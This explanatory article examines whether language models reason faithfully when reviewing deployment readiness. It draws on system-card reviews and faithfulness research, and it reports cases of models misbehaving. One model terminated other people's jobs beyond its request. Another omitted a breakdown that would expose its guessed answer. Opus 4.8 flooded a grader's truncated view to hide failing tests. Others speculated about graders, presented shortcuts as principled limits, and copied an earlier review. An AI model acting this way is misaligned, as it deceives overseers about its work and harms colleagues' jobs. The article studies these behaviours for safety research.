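# Rationalization in language models' reasoning about whether a system is ready for deployment

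## Language models as reviewers of release decisions

A release review assesses whether a system is ready for deployment, meaning ready for people outside the development team to use and depend on. The system might be an AI model, a change to a program's code or hospital software. The reviewer reads the evidence (test results, incident reports, lists of known faults) and judges the system ready, ready under conditions, or not ready. An approval becomes a sign-off when other people rely on it to release the system.

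Large language models now do some of the review work that only people used to do. Engineers have them check code changes, developers have them grade other models' output, and at least one AI company has a model check its safety documents against its internal records before publishing the documents. Much of these models' appeal is that they can write out reasoning along with a verdict, so a manager can read the stated reasons for an approval. But a model can write a good argument for a verdict it reached some other way, and then the manager learns little from the argument about how far to trust the approval.

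### Why safeguards are often unfinished at review

A safeguard is anything that prevents a harm or catches it early, such as an alarm, a filter on a model's output or a rule that a person must confirm an action. Teams do not always finish every safeguard before asking for a review. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, gives several reasons for this in the documents it publishes with its releases.

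A developer may have little time to decide whether a model is ready for deployment. In February 2026, Anthropic had a first usable version of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and had to decide whether its own staff could run it inside company systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks published with the model, the company kept it out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, the team replayed a week of real internal coding requests through the model, and security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block.

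The worst behaviour was discovered afterwards, in monitored use. A researcher asked one early version of the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed such behaviour. Its automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts. Limiting the model to a small group of testers also meant it wasn't tested on the variety of work it would later be given. The deadline focused attention on the most blatant failures. A longer check would fix some of these problems, but limiting access would still conflict with testing widely.

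Sometimes a better safeguard exists but has not reached the product. In browser tests of Claude Mythos 5, attackers hid instructions in web pages for the model to find. Anthropic found that 29.7% of attempts worked without safeguards and 6.5% worked with the safeguards then in use. An updated set of safeguards stopped every attempt, but Anthropic was still planning to roll it out when it published the system card reporting these results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes a fix that will take longer to reach users. About half of the training exercises in which the model operates a computer either rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic removed those exercises from future training runs, which helps the next model but not the ones already trained.

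A reviewer who asks whether everything is finished will usually find that it isn't, and must then decide whether what exists is enough. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes such a decision frankly. Anthropic admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It rates the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and adds that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. These statements are consistent, but the rating can't be calculated from the errors. Someone had to judge that these gaps were tolerable for this system, and a second careful reviewer might have judged otherwise.

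### An invented case: the medication scheduler

Suppose a hospital wants to deploy software that schedules patients' medication and asks a language model to review the release file. In tests the scheduler was right 99.2% of the time. The team planned five safeguards and has finished three. The scheduler has an alarm to warn staff of dangerous schedules. The team planned to test the alarm in 200 scenarios and has run 40, and the alarm failed in 3 of those. The file also includes a note that launch is on Monday. The model's verdict is "ready, with monitoring".

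The accuracy figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it means eight wrong schedules in every thousand and counts a dose given ten minutes late the same as a dose given twice. The alarm is meant to catch the dangerous errors, but it failed in 3 of the 40 scenarios run so far, or 7.5%. At that rate, it will fail in another 12 of the remaining 160. This estimate is imprecise, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.6% to about 20%, and even that assumes the team picked the 40 scenarios at random. If it ran the easy ones first, the true rate is probably higher than 7.5%.

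The monitoring condition in the verdict is also weaker than it looks, because monitoring only helps if a person or a system detects a bad schedule, and the alarm was supposed to do that. The verdict could still be right, since nurses may check every dose anyway, or the hospital's present system may make more mistakes than the new one. The launch date in the note about Monday has no bearing on whether the alarm works. A cue is a detail like this one, which should not affect the verdict but might.

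### Chain of thought, rationale and verdict

The model reviewing the scheduler first writes a chain of thought, also called its visible reasoning, in which it might list the safeguards, work out the alarm's failure rate and compare the risks of launching with those of waiting. It then gives its verdict, "ready, with monitoring", and a rationale, which is its justification for the verdict. There it might cite the high accuracy and write that monitoring will cover the remaining risk. The model may write the rationale after it has settled the verdict, and many readers never see the chain of thought.

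Reasoning is faithful when it states the factors that produced the verdict. Suppose a model's chain of thought dwells on Monday's launch and the awkwardness of a delay, but its rationale mentions only test accuracy. Anyone who can read both could spot the difference. If a note about the launch swayed the model but neither text mentions it, reading them won't reveal its influence.

A model's chain of thought and its final answer do not always match. Anthropic gives several examples in the system card for Claude Opus 5. In one training exercise, the model had to estimate how likely a body of code was to compile, a task close to a small release review. It repeatedly arrived at 0.85 in its chain of thought, then submitted 0.82 without explaining the small change. In another exercise, a picture puzzle about folding a cube, the model guessed the answer in its chain of thought from how such puzzles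 usually turn out. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, as if it had checked.

A case from Anthropic's monitoring of the same model is more troubling. The model calculated an answer of 3,300 to a multiple-choice accounting question, found no such option and tried to guess the answer key instead. It picked an option near 3,600. In its chain of thought, it noticed that a full breakdown of the liabilities would expose the inconsistency, and it decided to leave the breakdown out of its rationale. Anthropic saw misleading answers this serious in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. It could recognise them because it had the chain of thought. A person with only the rationale would have seen a tidy calculation and an answer, with no sign of the inconsistency.

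### Claude Mythos Preview reviews the Opus 4.8 assessment

A real review shows how much of this an outsider gets to see. Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it has a long section on alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Before publication, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the section to another model, Mythos Preview, for review. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and could direct subagents, helper models that look into particular points.

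Anthropic asked the reviewer to compare the draft with those discussions and judge whether it contained material misrepresentations, left out important concerns or had other important shortcomings. Typos and small mistakes were out of scope. The prompt said that Anthropic did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model or publish claims it could not stand behind, but otherwise preferred to be as transparent as possible. It asked for a short opinion fit for publication, which indicated that outsiders would read it.

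Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid". It judged that internal evaluations supported the draft's positive claims about honesty, reduced recklessness and adherence to the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. It reported no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omissions.

Mythos Preview's reservations about the draft are more informative than its approval. During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated in its reasoning about graders, the programs or models that score its outputs. Anthropic described this as the most concerning trend in the model's training but concluded that it had not led to more unwanted outward behaviour. Mythos Preview wrote that the draft should acknowledge more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which means behaving so as to score well in training instead of as the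 training intends. It also asked for a clearer link between two parts of the draft that discussed Opus 4.8's habit of stopping a task early and presenting this as a principled limitation, even though evidence from inside the model suggested that it recognised the shortcut. Finally, it recommended that Anthropic confirm that a claim about late-training transcripts was based on a check of the version being released.

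Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but it published the card without them. Its printed reply does not address the review's other two points.

The gap about training-gaming also shows how narrow the verdict was. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether a document matched the company's understanding, and a document can accurately describe thin testing. Anthropic did not ask in the prompt whether to release Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview gave no opinion on that in its review. Under Anthropic's procedure for its most serious risks, experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model affects the company's published risk analysis. In the scheduler example, Mythos Preview's role would be to check that the file honestly reported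 3 alarm failures in 40 scenarios, and someone else would decide whether 3 was too many.

The reviewer also depended on what staff had written down. A problem that nobody at Anthropic noticed would be missing from both the Slack channels and the draft, so comparing them would not reveal it. The same card records a much cruder case, in which Opus 4.8 exploited a limit on what a reviewer could read. A grading model saw only the last 400 kilobytes of a coding session and kept telling Opus 4.8 to continue while tests appeared to be failing. Opus 4.8 concluded that the grader was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed", and generated enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic classed such attempts as very rare.

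Shared assumptions could also cause a reviewer to miss problems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the card's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect what they have in common. It concludes only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. Anthropic has tested for one simple form of family bias, where a model grades a transcript more leniently after learning that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 showed this bias slightly, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. A blind spot shared by the whole family would be harder to find, because it would affect grades whether or not the grader was told who wrote the transcript.

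Anthropic published Mythos Preview's finished review of the Opus 4.8 section, with its verdict and rationale, but none of the reasoning behind it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which messages the model opened, which concerns it considered and dropped, or when it reached its verdict.

### The copied review

According to the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic added an operational note to the prompt asking Mythos Preview to avoid reading or anchoring on discussion of earlier reviews, and pointing out where it might come across them. Anthropic explains that without the note, the model found information about its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and by default wrote a very similar one instead of working from scratch.

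It is hard to say how bad this is, because the two models are close relatives and honest reviews of them would overlap. For example, the Opus 4.7 review, as Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes it, lists elevated evaluation awareness (a model's suspicion that it is in a test) among the concerns that received the most internal attention, and the printed Opus 4.8 review also mentions evaluation awareness. The Opus 4.8 card does not include the discarded text, so outsiders cannot measure the resemblance, but Anthropic evidently thought it close enough to change the prompt.

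Even if every sentence in a copied review happened to be true of the new draft, the review would mislead readers about the work behind it. When a paragraph names particular findings, it looks as if the reviewer compared the draft with a record, and most people would trust it more for that reason. In this case the model copied the review instead, which was much easier.

### Reviews in later system cards

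Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview has no such section. The company has repeated the exercise in the cards after Opus 4.8, each time with a Mythos model as the reviewer.

| System card | Reviewer | Main reservation | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No specific test for training-gaming | Agreed that better measurements would be ideal |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Reasons behind some trade-offs left out | Found the tone slightly too warm |
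| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | A pattern of shortcuts around approval not fully covered | Discussed the section's scope, after which the model revised its review |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Nothing on how the model directs other AI agents | Revised the draft and planned new tests |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Choice of incidents and blind spots to report | Defended the omissions |

All five reviews approve the draft. This could be because the drafts were honest or because the reviewer tends to approve whatever it receives. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by planting a false statement in a draft and seeing whether the reviewer catches it, but none of the five review sections describes such a test.

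In its review for Mythos 5, Mythos Preview wrote that it had assessed what Anthropic knows about "my alignment properties", as though it were the model under review. Anthropic points out the mistake in a caption. It may have been a slip of phrasing, or the model may have weighed the evidence while mistaking itself for the subject, which is a poor position for any reviewer. There is no way to tell without the chain of thought. Anthropic also says that the review, which was written for the public, was slightly warmer than seemed merited by the list of candidate concerns about the same draft that the model had supplied alongside it.

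The Sonnet 5 card prints a revised version of Mythos Preview's review. Anthropic's caption explains that the first version raised a minor concern that the draft omitted two regressions on guidelines for messages to suicidal users, and also a worry that it said too little about unprompted leaks of confidential information. The model then had a brief conversation with a human about what the section should cover, and the revised review contains neither point. Anthropic has historically treated the first subject as outside the section's scope, and the model concluded on further investigation that leaks had not become more common overall. Those are fair reasons, but both changes made the review milder, and readers would not know about them without the caption. The revised review does note differences in both directions: a missing caveat that would have made Sonnet 5 look better, and a passage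 gentler than the internal wording, which it attributes to "normal authorial discretion".

The Opus 5 card contains the best sign that these reviews are of some use. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass their claims on to users without verifying them. It also wrote that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them. Criticisms this specific would be hard to copy from a review of a different model. Anthropic revised the draft in response and said it would analyse multi-agent settings in future. However, in the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic still describes its automated audit as having relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios.

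That September card, the most recent of the five, contains something closer to an argument between the reviewer and Anthropic. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate and reported that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data, but it objected to the choice of what to include. The draft reported one incident in which the model read files outside the closed environment of an external test. Staff had internally grouped that incident with two related observations, which the card covers only in aggregate. Anthropic answered that describing those observations would require third parties' approval and that it considered them less concerning. Mythos 5 also complained that the list of audit blind spots was incomplete. Anthropic replied that the main internal discussion had concerned behaviours too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise. It left out one further audit result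 because the result was within noise. These may all be good answers, but outsiders have to take them on trust because they cannot see the internal record that the reviewer saw.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries use a more formal way of arguing that a system is ready, called an assurance case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Many teams draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and a solution is the evidence for the lowest-level claims. For the scheduler, the top goal might be that the software is acceptably safe on hospital wards. One strategy would be to address each hazard in turn. A smaller goal would then be that the alarm warns staff of dangerous schedules, and its solution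 would be the test report on the 40 scenarios.

A reviewer of an assurance case has to check its form, for instance that every goal has some support. The scheduler's diagram would pass this check because it has a test report under the alarm. The reviewer must also check whether the evidence is strong enough to support the claim. The diagram is weak on this second point because the report contains 3 failures and doesn't cover 160 scenarios. Specialists call such a reason to doubt part of an assurance case a defeater.

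*LLMs as Judges* (2025) examines the use of language models to automatically review assurance cases written in GSN. The study cites earlier work on using models to find defeaters, as well as a position paper whose title calls "one-size-fits-all" evaluation of language models for safety assurance harmful. This task is closer to a release decision than Anthropic's reviews are, because the reviewer assesses the safety argument itself rather than how well a report matches company records. But an assurance case arrives with its claims and evidence already laid out, whereas a release file may be an unsorted collection of test logs and messages that includes a launch date. Accurate verdicts also would not show whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. A model that agreed with expert reviewers on every diagram could still be reacting to something other than the defects it names, such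 as the length of the document.

### What a direct test would involve

An experimenter could test whether a model endorses deployment under partial safeguards, and whether its reasoning is faithful when it does, by giving it versions of the same release file that differ in one factor. For the scheduler, she could mark all five safeguards as finished in one version and only one in another, and see whether the verdict changes. In a separate comparison, she would keep the safeguards the same and move the launch from Monday to next spring. If the model approves more often when launch is close, the date is affecting the verdict, and she can check whether the chain of thought or the rationale mentions the date. Each version needs many runs because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

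Anthropic's published reviews are not such a test. Each card has one draft and one printed review, with no chain of thought, and the reviewer judged a report rather than a release. The note about earlier reviews is the closest to an experiment, since Anthropic saw the output with and without it and the text differed. But the company does not report whether the verdict or the reservations also differed, which would matter more than the wording.

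Much of the controlled evidence on faithfulness comes from related tasks, such as answering multiple-choice questions, judging texts and reviewing code. In a multiple-choice test, the experimenter knows the right answer, so she can see when a hint in the prompt leads the model away from it. The scheduler case has no agreed right answer, because competent hospital pharmacists might disagree over whether it is "ready, with monitoring" or "not ready". The experimenter therefore cannot tell from a single approval, even a well-argued one, whether Monday's launch swayed the model. She has to compare how often the model approves with and without the note in the file.

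## What makes a model's reasoning faithful to its verdict

A model's reasoning is faithful when the factors it gives are the ones that produced the verdict. Changing a factor and checking whether the verdict changes tests whether that factor had an effect. If the scheduler review cites the alarm's 3 failures in 40 scenarios, the model should approve less often when the file lists 20 failures instead. If the review never mentions Monday's launch, moving the launch should make little difference.

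*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of reasoning that fails this test. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender, so someone reading only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that gender affected the choice.

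Matton and colleagues turn the definition into a score. For each factor, they measure how far the model's answers shift when the factor changes, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also count how often the explanations present that factor as an influence. The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers. Suppose a model approves the medication scheduler in 60% of runs, and an experimenter changes one factor at a time:

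| Change to the file | Approval rate afterwards | Effect on the verdict (divergence) | Rationales citing the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 99.2% to 95% | 50% | 0.020 | 90% |
| Alarm failures fall from 3 to 0 | 65% | 0.005 | 80% |
| Launch moves from Monday to next spring | 35% | 0.127 | 0% |

The correlation in this invented case is about −0.98, because the model never cites the factor that matters most. Three factors are too few for a reliable correlation, which is why Matton and colleagues pool information across many questions. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model could score well while citing the launch date's influence in only one run out of fifty, if it cited the other factors even less often.

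### Plausible, correct and complete reasoning

Reasoning is plausible when it convinces the reader. The rationales in the table are unfaithful but plausible, since a careful reviewer would also discuss accuracy and alarm tests. The computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in 2020. Like them, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

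Faithful reasoning can also be incorrect. Suppose the model misreads the file and thinks the alarm failed in 3 of 200 scenarios, or 1.5%. It writes that this rate is tolerable and approves the system, though it would have refused if it had read the figure correctly. The reasoning is wrong, but it accurately shows why the model approved, and a pharmacist could find the mistake by reading it.

The first version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) required faithful reasoning to be procedurally correct as well as true to the model's decision process. The 2026 version (Barez, Wu and colleagues) no longer strictly requires sound reasoning, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The revision is slightly inconsistent, since it still includes soundness in a list of criteria it calls "jointly necessary". The looser definition is more useful to an auditor,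 who needs a faithful record of a mistake in order to find it.

Complete reasoning would list every influence on the verdict, however small. Suppose the model approves mainly because nurses check every dose, and writes this, but a paragraph about staff training also makes it slightly more favourable. Leaving out the training makes the reasoning incomplete but hardly misleading. Leaving out the launch date in the table is far worse, because a reader would wrongly predict the same verdict for a spring launch. Researchers disagree about how large an omission must be to make reasoning unfaithful, and the threshold is a matter of judgment.

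### Cue invariance

Nobody can vary every factor in a release file, so a full test of the causal definition is out of reach. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, who studied models that judge summaries, propose a narrower requirement called cue invariance. The experimenter keeps the evidence fixed and varies only a cue. Call the evidence X, the cue C and the verdict r. The first condition is:

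Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

In words, the probability of each verdict depends on the evidence and stays the same whatever the cue. If the model approves the scheduler in 60% of runs when the file has no launch date, it should also approve in 60% of runs when launch is on Monday. The second condition concerns the explanation, e:

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here φ is any measurable feature of the explanation, such as the number of sentences about the alarm, and E is the average over many runs. The cue should not change this average either. A model could meet the first condition but not the second if it approved in 60% of runs with or without the cue, but wrote twice as much about monitoring and half as much about the alarm's failures when launch was close. Tapwal and colleagues use "outcome anchoring" for a shift in the verdict and "rationale anchoring" for a shift in the explanation.

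They offer cue invariance as a "practical surrogate" for faithfulness, but a model could pass without being faithful. For example, a model might ignore the launch date, approve long files and reject short ones, and always write that it weighed the alarm tests. Both equations would hold if the experimenter varied the date but not the length. She could also measure the wrong features of the explanation and miss a change in its argument. Small shifts in the verdict are also easy to miss. If Monday's launch raises the approval rate from 60% to 70%, she needs about 360 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

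A model can be a bad reviewer and still reason faithfully. If it writes that it is approving the scheduler because launch is on Monday, and that is its real reason, the cue has changed both the verdict and the explanation. When a model breaks the first condition, the auditor therefore still has to read the reasoning to see whether the cue's influence is stated there.

Tapwal and colleagues start from a different formula, Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X), which they describe as a standard way to formalise faithfulness. It means that reading the explanation doesn't help someone who knows the evidence predict the verdict. This works poorly for a model whose verdict varies from run to run, because an honest explanation of why the scheduler is not ready makes "not ready" much easier to predict. Such an explanation would violate the formula, a problem that cue invariance avoids.

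### Hard cases

Sometimes a verdict has two causes, either of which would have been enough. Suppose the model would approve the scheduler for its accuracy alone, or just because a famous engineer wrote the file, but its rationale cites only accuracy. If an experimenter lowers the accuracy or removes the engineer's name, the model still approves because of the other factor. Changing one factor at a time, as Matton and colleagues do, would therefore suggest that neither matters. To see the effect of each, the experimenter has to remove both and then restore each by itself.

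Barez and colleagues describe something similar inside models, which can reach one answer by several internal routes. When researchers block one route, the model uses another. For example, a model asked for the square root of 144 still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. That step may have been a real route to the answer even though deleting it changed nothing. The stated reason in the scheduler case is also genuine, but the rationale omits that a much less accurate system could pass review because of a famous name. For a release decision, that omission is serious enough to call the rationale unfaithful.

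A model may also reach a verdict early and then check it. Some tests assume that the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects that the reasoning and the answer may both come from the same earlier computation. On an easy question, the model may reach the answer at once and then accurately explain why. The post compares some experiments to forcing a person to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, letting her choose the last word of "the language most commonly spoken in Paris is", and marking her as unfaithful if she answers "French".

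A model can form an early verdict and still reason faithfully if a later check could have overturned it. Suppose the model leans towards approving the scheduler, rereads the alarm results and confirms its view. If 20 failures would have changed its mind, the results are a real factor in the verdict and the reasoning can faithfully cite them. If it would have approved the scheduler whatever the results, the check is post-hoc justification, meaning reasoning written for a verdict that was already settled. Both cases might produce identical text, so an auditor has to change the alarm results and see whether the verdict changes.

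*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), a study of models trained on goals that conflicted with their later instructions, distinguishes unfaithful reasoning from motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner works towards a wanted outcome by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the others. A chain of thought that faithfully records motivated reasoning can still mislead. For example, if a model approved the alarm because it accepted the 37 successes without question and dismissed each of the 3 failures as a fluke, a chain of thought that showed this would be faithful even though the model's weighing of the evidence was biased.

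Under the causal definition, a model's wish to approve the system is also a cause of its verdict, because without that wish the model might have treated the failures as seriously as the successes. A chain of thought that shows the lopsided weighing but omits the wish is faithful about the steps, and it would be fully faithful if it mentioned the wish too. A test that varies only the evidence would probably pass a chain of thought with or without the wish, so an auditor has to check the quality of the weighing separately.

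### What published faithfulness scores measure

Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that they rely on proxies with different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic defines reasoning faithfulness as how accurately the reasoning reflects the model's later behaviour, and calls the model's faithfulness "very high". The card's automated audit includes a related metric, "unfaithful thinking". A judge model reads about 2,600 investigations of simulated and sandboxed situations and looks for private reasoning that would surprise, in an important way, someone who had seen only the output. By this measure, the rate of visibly unfaithful thinking fell by more than half from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

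The metric compares the model's private reasoning with what it tells the reader. If Monday's launch changed a review's verdict but neither text mentions the launch, the metric could not catch this, because nothing in the private reasoning would surprise the reader.

Another part of the card has an example of this gap. When a user asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that wasn't there, the model invented a description and never acknowledged in its chain of thought that the image was missing. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and found that a pattern they associate with missing attachments was active during the reasoning. They found the case by investigating transcripts that already looked concerning, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

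Anthropic also ran tests that come closer to the causal definition. One used maths and physics questions with a few known solution paths and checked whether the model's reasoning showed one of those paths when its answer was correct. Opus 4.8 did about as well as other recent Claude models. The test suits physics problems, where a correct answer presumably depends on a known method, but a release decision has no such list of paths. Anthropic left out the results of a set of intervention-based tests because the interventions had too little effect on recent Claude models for the scores to be informative. The small effect could reflect well on the models, or the interventions may have been weak.

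Other researchers insert a hint that changes the model's answer and count the reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint. The cause is then known, but the score depends heavily on what counts as a mention. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes a model that gets its answer from the clue "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This is unfaithful under a strict definition, because the model lied about where the calculation came from, but faithful under METR's relaxed definition, because the main steps are visible. METR found models unreliable by the strict standard even on complex clues, but more than 97% faithful by the relaxed one when they couldn't easily decode the clue without writing out their reasoning.

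*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, combines two other properties. It tests whether the reasoning and answer keep a consistent position, and whether planting a contrary argument changes the position the model takes afterward. A model that ignored the planted argument because it already had good grounds for its answer would fail the second part. These scores aren't interchangeable, so a release team that sees "high faithfulness" in a report needs to know which one it refers to.

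### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They would keep using it for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to verify it before treating it as an account of how the model reached its answer. One reason they give is that a model does many computations in parallel, while its written reasoning has to go one step at a time. They cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough lookup, something like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", with other addition features. When researchers asked how it did the sum, its answer described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

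They also surveyed 1,000 papers about chain of thought, using GPT-4o to classify excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. This includes 3.1% that relied on it for purposes such as human oversight or claiming that a system was safe enough to deploy. The estimates for particular fields are unreliable. For autonomous systems, the estimate fell from 63% in the 2025 version to 38% in the revision.

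*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) offers the best reply to this standard. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short explanation of a vast parallel computation must leave things out, so a missing hint may show only that the reasoning is incomplete. They tested whether reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence. First they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. Then they removed the hint from the question and substituted the reasoning the model had written while it could see the hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured one option, this second change clearly affected the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, which means the reasoning was helping to produce the answer even though it omitted the hint.

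This is good evidence that such reasoning can affect the verdict, but it gives the hospital little reason to trust the reasoning. Suppose Monday's launch leads the model to write an argument that plays down the alarm failures, and that argument then leads it to approve the system. The manager who reads the argument still doesn't learn that the launch date shaped it.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 answers per question and estimated how often at least one answer in a group would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the rate for groups of 16 was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in metadata, extra answers barely raised the rate for the small models. A release team usually reads one review, so it may never see a mention that appears somewhere in sixteen answers. The program they used to detect mentions was poor, with 36% precision and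 31% recall, though some of their main comparisons held up when they kept only reasoning with no hint words.

Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard than people, which critics consider unjustified. They argue that people's reasons in critical fields can be checked against documents, and that training can teach a model to hide its objectives in a way people don't normally learn. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations more freely than a person's thoughts. But in their revised paper, they accept that faithful reasoning need only describe the causally important factors, not every internal computation. This brings the two sides closer, though they still have to settle which factors are important. For the scheduler, the hospital can decide this before the review starts. It needs to know whether the alarm results, the unfinished safeguards, the author's name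 or the launch date changed the verdict, but not how the model divided 3 by 40.

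## Verdicts settled before the reasoning is written

A model may settle on "ready" before it writes a word, and the page it then writes about alarms and failure rates is post-hoc justification. Mythos Preview perhaps settled on "ready" this early when it copied its earlier review.

Ordinary training does little to prevent a model from settling on a verdict before it writes its reasoning, because training usually rewards a correct final answer whether or not the answer depended on the reasoning. An early verdict does harm only when it is wrong and the reasoning can no longer correct it.

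Researchers look for early verdicts by altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or by trying to read the answer from the model's activations before the reasoning starts.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote out its reasoning, which averaged about four sentences. The researchers then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't determine the answer.

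The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so reasoning was of little use there.

In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, and the correct working takes 24% of 30% to get 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%, so it was clearly using the written reasoning. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test.

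A model can rely on its reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more than it did on any other task except algebra. A reviewer's reasoning could likewise change its verdict on the scheduler without making the verdict better.

Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied less on their reasoning when the sums were easier. A more capable model reviewing the same file may therefore rely less on its written reasoning, which would make that reasoning a poorer guide to the verdict.

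Tests that insert errors into a model's written reasoning can overstate how much the model relies on that reasoning, because it may just be copying the stated answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrated this with school maths problems whose worked solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When just the answer line was removed first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, which showed that the model had mostly been copying the answer. When correct working ended in a wrong answer line, models with about 7 billion parameters almost never answered correctly, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

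Lanham and colleagues' second test is less exposed to this problem, because their model rewrote everything after the mistake. But the model nearly always stated its answer in its last steps, so cutting the final sentence often removed the answer too. An auditor who edits a review ending in "so the scheduler is ready" should delete that line first, because otherwise the model may just copy the verdict from it. Garcia also checked when answers became fixed as the models wrote, and found an early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases, though arithmetic gives a model good reason to settle on an answer late.

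### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked inside models for answers formed before the reasoning was written. They gave four kinds of yes-or-no question to five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

Each prompt ended with the words "Let's think step by step:". At the colon, the model has read the question but hasn't written any reasoning. The researchers recorded the activations at that point for 500 training questions, let the model reason and answer, and sorted the recordings by the answer it eventually gave. They then subtracted the average "no" recording from the average "yes" recording:

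w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space that serves as the probe. For a new question, the researchers measured how closely the model's activations pointed along w. Close alignment predicts that the model will answer "yes" once it has finished reasoning.

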